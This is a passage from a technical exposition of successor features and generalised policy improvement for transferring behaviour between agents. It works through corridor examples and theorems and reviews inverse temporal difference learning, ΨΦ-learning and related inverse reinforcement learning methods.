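where argmax picks the action with the largest value. A clone trained on equal amounts of both demonstrators' data would go left from cell 3 half the time.

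The learner repeats this comparison in every state, so it can follow one demonstrator part of the way and another for the rest. If it valued both coins equally, it would take the nearer coin each time, going left from cell 2 and right from cell 4. Neither demonstrator does that, so each earns only 0.81 from one of those cells, while the learner earns 1 from each.

To use the rule, the learner has to know its own w. It can estimate w by regression, finding the weights that best predict its rewards from the features. In the corridor, collecting each coin once would be enough to determine w. Pretrained models that use successor features also need some rewards for this step, though Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) needed only a handful of episodes in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*.

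### Why the maximum is safe when the values are exact

The GPI theorem of Barreto and colleagues covers any set of policies π₁, …, πₙ. Suppose the learner's estimates of their action values are never wrong by more than ε. Then the GPI policy π satisfies, for every state and action,

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

With exact values ε is zero, and the learner does at least as well as the best of the policies from any starting point.

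This isn't obvious, because the maximum over several policies generally isn't the value of any one policy. Suppose the learner makes one GPI choice and then follows whichever policy gave that choice its value. It earns the largest value available in that state, which is at least what any of the policies would earn by taking its own preferred action. If the learner makes another GPI choice in the next state, the same reasoning shows that this can't lower the return. The learner can keep adding GPI choices in this way, and discounting makes the steps after the last one matter less and less.

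In symbols, write Q_max for the largest of the exact values. Then for each policy πᵢ,

r + γ E[max_b Q_max(s′, b)] ≥ r + γ E[Q^πᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] = Q^πᵢ(s, a)

The left side is the value of taking action a, then making one GPI choice, then following the policy whose value function determined that choice. Repeating the step gives the theorem.

The policies don't have to be good, which helps when the demonstrators' skill is unknown. But the learner is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the best of these policies, so if the demonstrators are all bad drivers, the learner may drive badly too.

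### How close the learner gets to the best possible policy

A second theorem compares the learner with the best policy for its own task. Suppose each known policy is optimal for some preference vector wⱼ. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here Q* is the optimal value for the learner's own preferences w, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from w to the nearest preference vector for which the learner has a policy. The learner should therefore do well if an agent with similar preferences has already solved the problem.

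If two reward functions never differ by more than δ on a single step, any policy's returns under them differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). The proof applies this bound twice, once for each switch between the learner's reward and the demonstrator's, which gives the factor of 2.

This bound is a worst case and is often loose. The learner with w = (0.2, 1) is 0.2 away from a green-seeker with w = (0, 1). With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the bound allows a loss of up to 4, even though no return in the corridor exceeds 1. The actual loss is zero, because heading right is also the best policy for the learner. The bound would rule out some possible outcomes here only if the distance were below 0.05. It also assumes optimal policies, and a soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes add to the learner's possible loss.

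Both theorems assume shared dynamics, but a motorcycle and the lorry it watches have different dynamics. Nikulski (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, derives a GPI bound that grows with the mismatch between two tasks' dynamics and reduces to the existing guarantees when the dynamics match. The result covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features.

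Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a world of four rooms containing 12 objects in three classes. Every 20,000 steps they drew new rewards for the classes at random between −1 and 1, and the agent worked through 250 such tasks. It kept the successor features from each task and used GPI on the next. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which roughly doubled the return of plain Q-learning. In a separate test, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions, and its performance also improved on the other 8.

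In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) repeated the room experiment in three dimensions, where the agent saw only a camera image. After training on a few base tasks, the agent picked up very good policies for new combinations of rewards almost instantly, because it only had to learn w. These included tasks with objects to avoid, although the base tasks contained only positive rewards. On some tasks, agents that learned in the ordinary way eventually matched or outperformed it.

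In all these experiments, the agent reused its own earlier policies. It could practise them, and it had seen the rewards used to train them. The experiments therefore support GPI as a way of combining policies, but they don't test whether a learner can recover usable successor features from the behaviour of unfamiliar agents.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose a car's only reward feature is its speed, and the learner wants to stay close to 50 km/h. No weight on speed can express this, since a linear reward always favours either faster or slower driving. The successor feature doesn't show whether the car stays close to 50 either, because driving at a steady 50 and alternating between 100 and 0 give almost the same discounted total.

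One remedy is to predict how often each feature value will occur instead of predicting the total. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GPI in this form:

Q(s, a) = Σ_φ ξ(s, a, φ) R(φ)

where ξ(s, a, φ) is the predicted discounted frequency of the feature value φ. The reward can then be any function of the features. The price is a separate prediction for every value that the features can take, which could be a great many on a real road.

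This doesn't help when a feature is missing altogether. Suppose the corridor learner is also penalised for entering cell 4, and Φ has no entry for that. With a penalty of 0.3, going right from cell 3 is worth 0.6 and going left for the red coin is worth 0.18, so GPI still chooses correctly even though its values are wrong. With a penalty of 0.8, going right is worth only 0.1, but GPI still goes right and gets 0.08 less than it would by going left.

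Barreto and colleagues extended the bound to this situation in their 2018 paper. For a learner with any reward r,

‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference over all states and actions. The reward rᵢ is a stand-in for r that the features can express, and the rewards rⱼ belong to the tasks with known policies. The learner pays for how badly the features approximate its reward, and then for the distance from that approximation to the nearest known task. To test this, they trained an agent on base tasks that could only represent equal rewards for two of the four object types, then gave it tasks where those rewards differed. Performance fell on some tasks but held up fairly well in general.

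### A goal that no known policy serves

Good features don't help if no agent has behaved in a useful way. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent whose base tasks contain only objects to avoid, so standing still is optimal in all of them. The features can describe a task with desirable objects, but GPI would have only policies for standing still to choose from. Barreto and colleagues leave open which set of behaviours would serve a wide range of goals.

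In the corridor, suppose every demonstrator always heads left and the learner wants only green, so w = (0, 1). From cell 3 both actions have a value of 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. From cell 4 it would step right, because GPI calculates the value of taking any one action and then following a known policy. So GPI can find a green coin that is one step away but not one that is two steps away.

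The clumsier demonstrator, which steps left 85% of the time, would help more. Its green entries from cell 3 are 0.003 for left and 0.15 for right, so a green-seeking learner using GPI would go right from there and from every other cell, and always reach the green coin. A learner can therefore work out its whole route from a demonstrator with the opposite goal, provided that the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner estimates their consequences accurately. In a larger world, useful mistakes would be rarer and their effects harder to distinguish from estimation error.

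Successor features make it quick to evaluate known policies under a new reward, but they can't directly produce the optimal policy for it. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this among their main limits. The same limit is useful for studying people. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* compares a model that reconsiders only the best strategies from training with one that evaluates every possible solution. The two models predict different choices on new tasks, so experimenters can tell them apart.

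The practical answer is to let the learner develop its own policy and add it to the set. When Barreto and colleagues tried this on tasks with only positive rewards, the new policy added little, and the agent kept switching among the old ones. On tasks with negative rewards, GPI selected the new policy more and more often, and the agent eventually did better than it had with the old policies alone.

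### One value that is too high

Because GPI takes a maximum, it is more likely to act on estimates that are too high than on estimates that are too low. Suppose the learner with w = (0.2, 1) makes a single mistake, estimating the value of stepping left from cell 3 and then following the rightward policy as 0.929 instead of 0.729. That is higher than the 0.9 for stepping right, so the learner goes left to cell 2. Its estimates there are correct, and right (0.81) beats left (0.2), so it goes back to cell 3 and repeats the mistake. It walks back and forth forever and never collects a coin. The error of 0.2 reduces its return by 0.9, which is well within the loss of 4 that the GPI theorem permits.

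Each extra demonstrator adds good options, but also estimates that could be too high. Barreto and colleagues noticed this problem and kept updating whichever successor features had determined the chosen action. In the corridor, each trip to cell 2 would then lower the inflated value until the learner stopped going there. The update requires knowing what the old policy would do in the next state, which their agent could compute because it had stored its own earlier policies.

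This is harder with recordings of other agents, because GPI also needs values for actions the demonstrator never took. A demonstrator that always walks left from cell 3, for example, never shows what happens after a step to the right. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) studied a related method that predicts future states instead of features, and found that it overestimated the value of actions missing from its data, especially when the data was scarce or poor. When Jeen removed all leftward moves from the data for a simple maze, the method failed to reach either of two targets, while a version that lowers its value estimates for missing actions reached both.

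Because the agents share the same dynamics, the learner knows that stepping right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 if any agent has taken that step. It can then combine this with the leftward demonstrator's behaviour in cell 4, provided it has a record or a good guess of what that demonstrator does there.

### What the classical method needs in advance

Everything so far assumed that the learner has the features Φ. In the corridor they were obvious, but a learner in traffic would have to find out whether other drivers care about speed, gaps, lane changes or something else.

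Barreto and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the features from rewards. In the four-rooms environment, one version of their agent used the rewards from its first 20 tasks to fit a shared set of features, with separate weights for each task. This version reached good performance sooner than one given the exact features, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and gave the agent more to learn from at each step.

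The 2018 paper simplifies this by using the agents' rewards as features. Suppose one agent has preferences (1, 0) and another has (1, −1). On every step, the first agent's reward equals the red feature, and subtracting the second agent's reward from it gives the green feature. Any weighted sum of the original features is therefore also a weighted sum of the two agents' rewards. This works as long as there are as many independent tasks as features. Each successor feature then becomes an ordinary action value, which is what one agent's policy would earn under another agent's reward.

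The change also made learning more stable. When Barreto and colleagues learned Φ and Ψ at the same time, training could become unstable because Ψ predicts future values of Φ, so its target moved whenever Φ changed. Ψ also determined how the agent behaved, and therefore which data it used to learn Φ. Rewards observed directly from the environment gave Ψ a fixed target.

No-reward demonstrations don't provide that target. Filos and colleagues point out that conventional methods for estimating another agent's successor features need its rewards, its preferences or the reward features, but the learner sees only states and actions. The learner could use its own reward as the single feature, clone each demonstrator's policy and estimate how much of that reward the policy would collect. But this would reveal nothing about what the demonstrators value, and the learner would have to start again if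 its own goal changed. The demonstrations would also be of no use until the learner had found some reward itself, such as a coin.

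## Inverse temporal difference learning

Filos and colleagues introduced inverse temporal difference (ITD) learning for this problem. The method estimates successor features from behaviour alone. It reverses the usual order by first searching for successor features and preferences that would make the demonstrators act as they did, and then deriving the reward features that add up to those successor features.

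Ordinary temporal difference learning holds Φ fixed and adjusts Ψ to satisfy the Bellman equation. ITD learning is called "inverse" because it starts from Ψ and solves the same equation for Φ.

### The method with one demonstrator

With a single demonstrator, there is no need for a preference vector, so Filos and colleagues set w to 1. Ψ is then the ordinary action value Q, and Φ is the reward. ITD learning finds a Q whose soft-optimal policy matches the recorded behaviour, and then a reward consistent with Q.

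Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor wants only the red coin, which is worth 10 to it, and acts soft-optimally with β = 1. Its values take its own later slips into account, so they are mostly a little lower than ten times the values in the first section's table:

| Cell | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7.71 | 91% |
| 3 | 8.81 | 6.93 | 87% |
| 4 | 7.71 | 0 | over 99.9% |

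With enough recordings, an observer can estimate the last column, and the log-odds then give the gap between the two values in each cell. Suppose the observer's fit happens to find exactly the values in the table. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the demonstrator's next action. Going left from cell 2 ends the episode, so nothing is subtracted and the reward is 10. Going left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, where the demonstrator's average value is 9.79, so the reward is 8.81 − 0.9 × 9.79 = 0. Every other step also gets 0. The observer has never seen a reward, but it correctly concludes that only the red coin pays.

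Finding those values was lucky, though. The fit would have matched the behaviour equally well with both values in cell 3 lower by 2, but the subtraction would then have produced a shaped version of the true reward.

### The full algorithm

Each demonstrator k has its own successor features Ψᵏ and preference vector wᵏ, but all demonstrators share Φ. Filos and colleagues use neural networks for Ψᵏ and Φ, and learn wᵏ as a short list of numbers. Each round of training has four steps.

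1. *Sample some trajectories from the demonstrations.* The tag on each trajectory shows which Ψᵏ and wᵏ to train.

2. *Fit the demonstrator's actions.* The algorithm adjusts Ψᵏ and wᵏ to reduce the cloning loss:

   L_BC = −E log [ exp(Ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ) / Σ_b exp(Ψᵏ(s, b) · wᵏ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the soft-optimal rule assigns to the demonstrator's recorded action, so the loss is low when this probability is high.

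3. *Keep the preferences sparse.* When it updates wᵏ, the algorithm also penalises the sum of the absolute values of its entries, multiplied by 0.05 in all the experiments. This pushes entries that do little work toward zero.

4. *Make the features add up.* The algorithm adjusts Φ and Ψᵏ to reduce the ITD loss:

   L_ITD = E ‖ Ψᵏ(s, a) − Φ(s, a) − γΨᵏ(s′, a′) ‖

It treats the last term as a fixed target, so it can't reduce the loss by changing the next step's prediction to suit the current one.

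The rounds continue until the training budget runs out. Demonstrator k's inferred reward is then Φ(s, a) · wᵏ. The procedure uses only stored records, without any interaction with the environment.

Step 2 alone would be behaviour cloning with an unusual network, and the entries of Ψᵏ would be arbitrary numbers whose weighted sum predicts actions. Step 4 turns them into running totals. Because Φ is shared, they are totals of the same quantities for every demonstrator. Apart from some shared network layers that process the observations, one demonstrator's records affect what the algorithm learns about another only through Φ.

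The length of wᵏ reflects how determinedly demonstrator k pursues its goal, but only relative to other demonstrators, because doubling every w while halving Φ and every Ψ leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Features can also be mixed without affecting the predictions. For example, instead of one feature per coin, Φ could be (0.71, 0.71) for collecting red and (0.71, −0.71) for collecting green. A red-seeker would then need preferences of (0.71, 0.71), whose entries sum to 1.41. With one feature per coin, it needs only (1, 0), whose entries sum to 1, so the sparsity penalty favours the unmixed version. Filos and colleagues found that the penalty made the number of features less critical but had little effect on overall performance.

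### What Theorem 1 proves

The theorem states that if both losses reach their minimum, each demonstrator's recovered reward equals its true reward up to scale and shaping. The proof assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator with noise level ν, which is 1/β in the earlier notation.

The cloning loss is lowest when the predicted action probabilities equal the true ones. The soft-optimal rule ignores any amount added to all the actions in a state, so at the minimum

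Ψᵏ(s, a) · wᵏ = Q(s, a)/ν + F(s)

where Q is the demonstrator's true action value and F can be any function of the state. The proof then sets the ITD loss to zero, solves for Φ and takes the dot product with wᵏ:

Φ(s, a) · wᵏ = [Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)]/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)

According to the proof, the expression in brackets is the true reward. The F terms are potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

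The gap in this argument is that the bracket equals the true reward only on average. When the demonstrator steps left from cell 3, it usually goes left again from cell 2, and the bracket is 8.81 − 0.9 × 10, or about −0.2. The other 9% of the time it turns back to the right, and the bracket is about 1.9. Φ has only one value for stepping left from cell 3, so it can't match both, and the ITD loss can't reach zero. The corridor is deterministic, so the variation here comes entirely from the demonstrator's random choice of actions, which the theorem assumes. In a random environment, the same action can also lead to different next states, so again a single sampled transition can't give the true reward.

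Squaring the loss would repair the proof. The best single value for Φ would then be the average of the sampled values, which in this example is 0, the true reward. More generally, expectations would replace Q(s′, a′) and F(s′), and the conclusion would still follow. However, Filos and colleagues write the loss as a distance without a square, and minimising an average distance gives a median. In the corridor the median is −0.2, a small error. The error could matter more on a road, where a dangerous move may cause a crash once in 100 times and the median would ignore it.

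The conclusion also depends on how the demonstrator plans. The bracket averages to the true reward if Q is the value of the demonstrator's own noisy policy, as in the table above. But a maximum causal entropy agent's values also include a bonus for acting randomly. ITD learning would count part of this bonus as reward, so the agent would appear to like entering states where it then acts unpredictably. For a state where such an agent takes the better of two actions 87% of the time, the false reward is about 0.35. This is small compared with a coin worth 10, but it would be relatively larger for a careless demonstrator or one with weak preferences.

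### Does a common set of features exist?

With several demonstrators, the same Φ must satisfy the equation for every demonstrator. Filos and colleagues argue that the result covers all of them because the proof makes no assumptions about k, but the proof does assume that such a Φ exists.

If there are at least as many features as demonstrators, some Φ always fits the demonstrators' rewards exactly, because each demonstrator can have a feature equal to its own reward and a preference vector that selects it. But this Φ would only list the demonstrators' rewards, and might be useless to a learner with a new goal. With fewer features than demonstrators, an exact fit requires the rewards to be combinations of a few shared quantities, which is what the low-rank methods discussed two sections later assume. The FruitBot experiments used 64 features, and Filos and colleagues describe demonstrations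 from three agents for that game, so a good fit there is weak evidence of shared structure.

### Using one agent's successor features with another's preferences

The cloning loss depends on Ψᵏ only through its product with the demonstrator's own preferences, while GPI multiplies Ψᵏ by the learner's preferences. Suppose the red-seeker has w = (10, 0). The cloning loss multiplies the green entries of the red-seeker's Ψ by zero, so they could be 0 or 50 without changing the loss, but a learner that wants the green coin would rely on them.

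Only the ITD loss constrains the green entries, by requiring each one to equal the current green feature plus the discounted green entry at the next step. If a green-seeker's records have already determined the green feature, this amounts to ordinary temporal difference learning on the red-seeker's trajectories. The algorithm learns from the green-seeker that green coins matter, and from the red-seeker how often the red-seeker's behaviour leads to them.

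This can work only for steps that appear in the recordings. The red-seeker goes right from cell 4 about once in 2,200 visits, so a small set of recordings probably doesn't include that step. The correct green entry for it is 1, since the step collects the coin. The cloning loss covers actions that the demonstrator didn't take, but it only makes them unattractive under the demonstrator's own preferences. The green entry therefore depends on how the network generalises from other states, which exposes GPI to the overestimates described in the previous section.

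Sharing Φ does prevent another error. If an observer inferred each demonstrator's reward separately, the rewards might include different shaping, which would distort comparisons between the demonstrators' policies. When every Ψᵏ is a total of the same Φ, any shaping affects all the policies equally and cancels out.

The learner still has to find its own w, and shaping can make this harder. A red feature that also penalises leaving cell 3 won't match the rewards of a learner that is rewarded only for collecting red coins. The learner can use its own rewards to correct this mismatch, which it can't do from the demonstrations alone.

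### Experiments

To test the inferred rewards, Filos and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on them and measured how much true reward it collected. A score of 1.0 means that it did as well as the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. They used the roundabout simulation, CoinGrid and FruitBot, a video game in which the agent sees only the screen and has to collect fruit while avoiding other objects and walls. The table gives the mean and standard error over three runs:

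| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| ITD learning | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |

ITD learning has a clear lead on the roundabout. In CoinGrid it leads GAIL by 0.04, which is about the size of the uncertainty with three runs. Filos and colleagues describe ITD learning as competitive in FruitBot, which is fair, but plain cloning has the highest mean there and no method scores much more than a third of what is achievable.

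The other three methods received labels showing which task each demonstration came from. ITD learning instead uses each agent's identity tag, which groups the data in much the same way if each agent has one goal.

All the demonstrators in this test were experts, so the results don't show how ITD learning copes with unknown skill. The new agent also trained in the same environment as the demonstrators, so a high score doesn't rule out shaping in the inferred rewards that would matter under different dynamics.

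Filos and colleagues also trained ITD learning with four features in CoinGrid and mapped how active each one was across the grid. One feature was most active at red coins, another at green coins, and the other two at yellow coins. Weighted sums of these features can therefore express a preference for any combination of colours. This is better than the theorem guarantees, since heavily shaped features spread over the whole grid would have explained the behaviour equally well. The yellow features are a little surprising, because the appendix describes demonstrators that collected red or green coins. Perhaps the demonstrators steered around yellow coins, which would also show that yellow mattered to them. The maps are a visual check on one small world, with no numerical score.

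With too few features, Φ couldn't express the differences between the agents' rewards, and performance fell. Performance was fairly stable with medium and large numbers of features, which Filos and colleagues attribute to the sparsity penalty. They chose the smallest number that worked well in each environment, which was 4 in CoinGrid, 8 on the highway and 64 in FruitBot.

In a separate test on the roundabout, they trained on 80% of the demonstrations and predicted the other agents' actions in the remaining 20%. Behaviour cloning was right slightly more than 80% of the time, and ITD learning alone did about as well. Requiring the successor features to be consistent from one step to the next didn't by itself make the predictions more accurate on new data.

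### How other methods get from behaviour to reward

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) had already used the same order of steps as ITD learning in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. They train a classifier that scores each action and predicts that the expert will choose the one with the highest score, then treat the scores as action values. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes the next step, which applies a reversed Bellman equation to express the reward in terms of Q, as in the corridor example. A regression then gives the final reward function. Klein and colleagues proved that the expert is nearly optimal for this reward, and their method compared well with others in simulations of a car climbing a hill and of highway driving.

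With one demonstrator, ITD learning is close to a neural network version of Klein and colleagues' method. The main difference is that their method assumes an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Its behaviour shows which action has the highest value but not by how much, so the estimated gap depends on the classifier. With a soft-optimal demonstrator, the gap can be inferred from how often it takes each action. ITD learning also adds the shared features, which a method for one task does not have.

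The same group had earlier used successor features in the usual way, computing them from given features. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, estimate the expert's expected feature totals and use them as inputs to a classifier, whose weights then define the reward. This avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem but requires the features to be supplied.

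Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, learn the features in a separate first stage. They train one network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, and use its shared hidden layers as Φ. They then use ordinary temporal difference learning to estimate Ψ for a candidate policy. Their method searches for preferences under which the expert does better than every policy tried so far, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeats.

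Features learned this way capture whatever helps to predict actions and movement, which may include things that no agent cares about. In ITD learning, by contrast, Φ must be consistent with successor features that explain the demonstrators' choices. Because the method of Lee and colleagues trains policies repeatedly, it also depends on a good initial policy. It starts with a near-copy of the expert, because the stored data contain little information about policies that behave very differently. On three standard control tasks, it came close to expert performance with about a tenth of the data that two earlier offline methods needed. All the data in these tests came from a single expert policy.

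### Avoiding the sampled next action

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, also recover a reward by subtracting future value from Q, but they assume a maximum causal entropy demonstrator and subtract a different quantity:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)]

The logarithm is the value of the next state to such an agent, including its bonus for acting randomly. It takes every possible next action into account, so the result doesn't depend on which one the demonstrator chose. The next state can still be random, so Garg and colleagues compute a reward for each observed transition and point out that its average over next states is the reward for the action. The proof of Theorem 1 leaves out this averaging.

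IQ-Learn has no separate reward network, because Q already determines the reward. In one version for stored data, its loss is the cloning loss plus a penalty on the square of the implied reward. Adding the same amount to every action's Q-value in a state does not change the cloning loss, and the penalty fixes this amount by keeping the implied rewards small. ITD learning penalises the preference vectors but not the reward.

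Given a single demonstration of controlling a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a one-legged hopping robot, the rewards it inferred had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. These results are stronger than those Filos and colleagues report for ITD learning, but IQ-Learn was tested on different tasks and with one objective at a time. If the data mixed red-seekers with green-seekers, a single Q could only describe their average behaviour. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards can't easily be reused elsewhere. The shaped rewards from ITD learning have the same limitation.

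### Matching behaviour without explaining it

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses successor features to imitate an expert without inferring what it wants. The learner's temporary preferences are the difference between the expert's expected feature totals and its own.

Suppose the expert always heads left from cell 3, so its totals are (0.9, 0). A learner that moves at random has totals of about (0.38, 0.38). The difference is (0.52, −0.38), so for now the learner is rewarded for red coins and penalised for green ones. As its behaviour approaches the expert's, the difference shrinks toward zero. The features come from a separate representation-learning method that runs alongside. They can depend on states alone, so the records don't have to include the expert's actions. However, the learner has to practise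 in the environment.

Jain and colleagues report average scores 16% higher than those of competing methods on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration per task. But the method aims to reproduce the expert's totals, including the effects of its mistakes, so it doesn't help a learner with a different goal. The temporary preferences depend partly on the learner's current mistakes, so they aren't an estimate of the expert's goal.

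Jain and colleagues group ITD learning, the method of Filos and colleagues, with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a policy and a critic train against each other, as in GAIL. This description doesn't fit ITD learning well. Its two losses train the same successor features, but neither depends on a competing policy, and the training loop involves no reinforcement learning.

### Later changes to the method

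*Basis for Intentions (2022)* keeps the ITD loss but learns the features before using any demonstrations. An agent first practises a variety of tasks by reinforcement learning. It learns a Φ shared across tasks, along with successor features Ψ and a preference vector for each task, and the ITD loss keeps Φ and Ψ consistent. To infer a demonstrator's intention, the agent then refines Ψ using the demonstrations and further experience in the environment.

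Observed rewards constrain Φ in a way that behaviour alone can't, which should remove much of the freedom to shape or mix the features. However, somebody has to provide practice tasks with rewards, and these tasks have to cover the things that demonstrators might care about. If none of the practice tasks involved green coins, little in training would lead the agent to learn a feature for them.

Theorem 1 describes perfect minimisers and does not bound the error in a reward learned from limited data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* provides such bounds for its own method, which also clones the behaviour first and recovers the reward afterwards. The bounds have separate terms for errors in the estimated policy and errors in Q.

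Errors in the policy can be large for rare actions. If the red-seeker's records never show it going right from cell 4, the cloning loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between left and right grows without limit. An agent indifferent to green coins then looks the same as one that would do anything to avoid them.

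## ΨΦ-learning: combining other agents' behaviour with one's own rewards

ITD learning gives the learner a set of reward features, plus successor features and preferences for every demonstrator. It can't determine which demonstrators are worth following, because that depends on the learner's own rewards, which ITD learning never uses. ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "sci-fi"), the second algorithm of Filos and colleagues, does use these rewards. The learner acts in the environment, infers its own preference vector from the rewards it receives, and then applies GPI to the demonstrators' policies. It also uses Q-learning to learn its own policy, which should take over wherever the demonstrators' policies aren't useful.

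### Tying the features to a real reward

The learner's rewards enter through the reward loss

L_R = E | Φ(s, a) · w − r |

where w is the learner's preference vector and the average covers the steps in its own experience, B. The algorithm uses this loss in two ways. With Φ fixed, it finds the w that best predicts the learner's rewards. With w fixed, it adjusts Φ.

A learner in the corridor gets 1 for the green coin and 0.2 for the red one. ITD learning leaves the scale of the features open, so it might arrive at a red feature of 2 for collecting the red coin and a green feature of 4 for collecting the green coin. After collecting each coin once, the learner can solve 2w₁ = 0.2 and 4w₂ = 1, which gives w = (0.1, 0.25). A demonstrator that always heads right now has Ψ(3, right) = (0, 3.6), and 3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9, so the value is the same as before despite the different scale. Filos and colleagues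 describe fitting w as least-squares regression, although they write the loss without a square. Both versions give the same answer here because the features fit the rewards exactly.

Adjusting Φ helps remove shaping, which demonstrations alone can't do. Suppose the green feature also includes −2 for every step out of cell 3 and +1.8 for every step into it. Φ · w then predicts a reward of −0.5 for leaving cell 3. The learner gets 0, so the reward loss pushes the feature's value for that step back toward 0. This doesn't make the demonstrators harder to predict, because their green entries in cell 3 rise by 2 for both actions, and adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't change the cloning loss. The learner's rewards therefore help to choose among features that explain the demonstrations equally well.

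However, this correction doesn't apply to features with zero weight in the learner's own reward, because the gradient of the reward loss with respect to Φ is a multiple of w. A learner rewarded only for green would leave any shaping in the red feature, and would have to deal with it later if its goal changed to red.

Features can also lose their meaning. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) shows that if an agent learns Φ and Ψ together from images using only the temporal difference loss, Φ may converge to a constant vector. Ψ, the future total of Φ, is then constant too, so the Bellman equation holds even though the features carry no information. ΨΦ-learning has two other losses that counteract this. Minimising the cloning loss requires values that differ between actions, and minimising the reward loss requires features that change when a coin gives a reward.

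The review *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that successor features are difficult to learn while the underlying features are changing, and ΨΦ-learning changes Φ throughout training. It reduces this problem by computing targets from an older copy of the networks, which it refreshes every 100 updates on the highway and every 2,500 in FruitBot. *Basis for Intentions* goes further in its practice phase, where it trains Φ on rewards alone and then fits Ψ to the result, because this makes training more stable.

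### One round of training

Each round begins with an episode in the environment and ends with updates to the networks. Suppose one demonstrator in the corridor always heads left, another always heads right, and the learner already has the features and preferences above.

1. *Infer the preferences.* Before each action, the learner refits w to the rewards in B. Here it gets (0.1, 0.25) again.

2. *Choose an action.* The learner applies GPI to the demonstrators' successor features and its own. In cell 3, the highest value under either demonstrator's policy is still 0.9, for stepping right. The learner's own network has had little training and gives, say, 0.05 for left and 0.02 for right, so the learner steps right.

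3. *Store the result.* The entry (3, right, 4, 0) goes into B. The learner repeats the first three steps until the episode ends, here with (4, right, 5, 1).

4. *Add new demonstrations.* If other agents are acting nearby, their latest states and actions go into D.

5. *Run ITD learning on D.* This updates Φ and every demonstrator's Ψᵏ and wᵏ.

6. *Correct the features.* The algorithm samples steps from B and adjusts Φ to reduce the reward loss.

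7. *Update the learner's own successor features, Ψ_own.* The algorithm uses two losses:

   L_Q = E | Ψ_own(s, a) · w − r − γ maxₐ′ Ψ_own(s′, a′) · w |

   L_TD = E ‖ Ψ_own(s, a) − Φ(s, a) − γΨ_own(s′, a′) ‖

L_Q is ordinary Q-learning, with Ψ_own · w in place of Q. Once the learner has learned that stepping right from cell 4 is worth 1, the target for stepping right from cell 3 is 0.9. But L_Q constrains only the weighted sum, so the correct vector, (0, 3.6), meets this target, and so does (9, 0), which predicts red coins that the learner will never collect. A learner with (9, 0) would behave well until its preferences changed, and would then badly misestimate the value of its own policy. L_TD rules out (9, 0) because it sets a target for the whole vector, (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 4) = (0, 3.6).

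The two losses correspond to slightly different policies. L_Q uses the best next action by the learner's own estimates, while L_TD uses the next action the learner actually took, perhaps long ago or because a demonstrator's policy looked better at the time. The two targets should get closer as the learner's behaviour stabilises and newer experience fills B. Until then, they can push Ψ_own towards different values.

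Since GPI acts on the largest value, a single overestimate can make it choose the wrong action. Filos and colleagues therefore train two versions of every Ψ and act pessimistically with respect to the pair, presumably by using the lower value. In the earlier example of an inflated estimate, one version might value the wrong step at 0.929 and the other at the correct 0.729. The learner would then use 0.729 and take the right step, worth 0.9. This works when the two versions make different errors. But both learn from the same records, so if a demonstrator never took some action, both estimates of its value are guesses and may both be too high.

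### What Theorem 2 guarantees

The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues limits the learner's loss in terms of its distance from the nearest demonstrator's preferences and an error ε in the estimated values. In ΨΦ-learning the features and the successor features are both learned, so the values can be wrong for two reasons. Theorem 2 of Filos and colleagues accounts for them separately:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ [2 / (1 − γ)] [φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + 2δ_r + ‖w‖ δ_Ψ + δ_r / (1 − γ)]

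Here δ_r is the largest one-step error from writing any agent's reward as a weighted sum of the learned features, and δ_Ψ is the largest error in a demonstrator's successor features.

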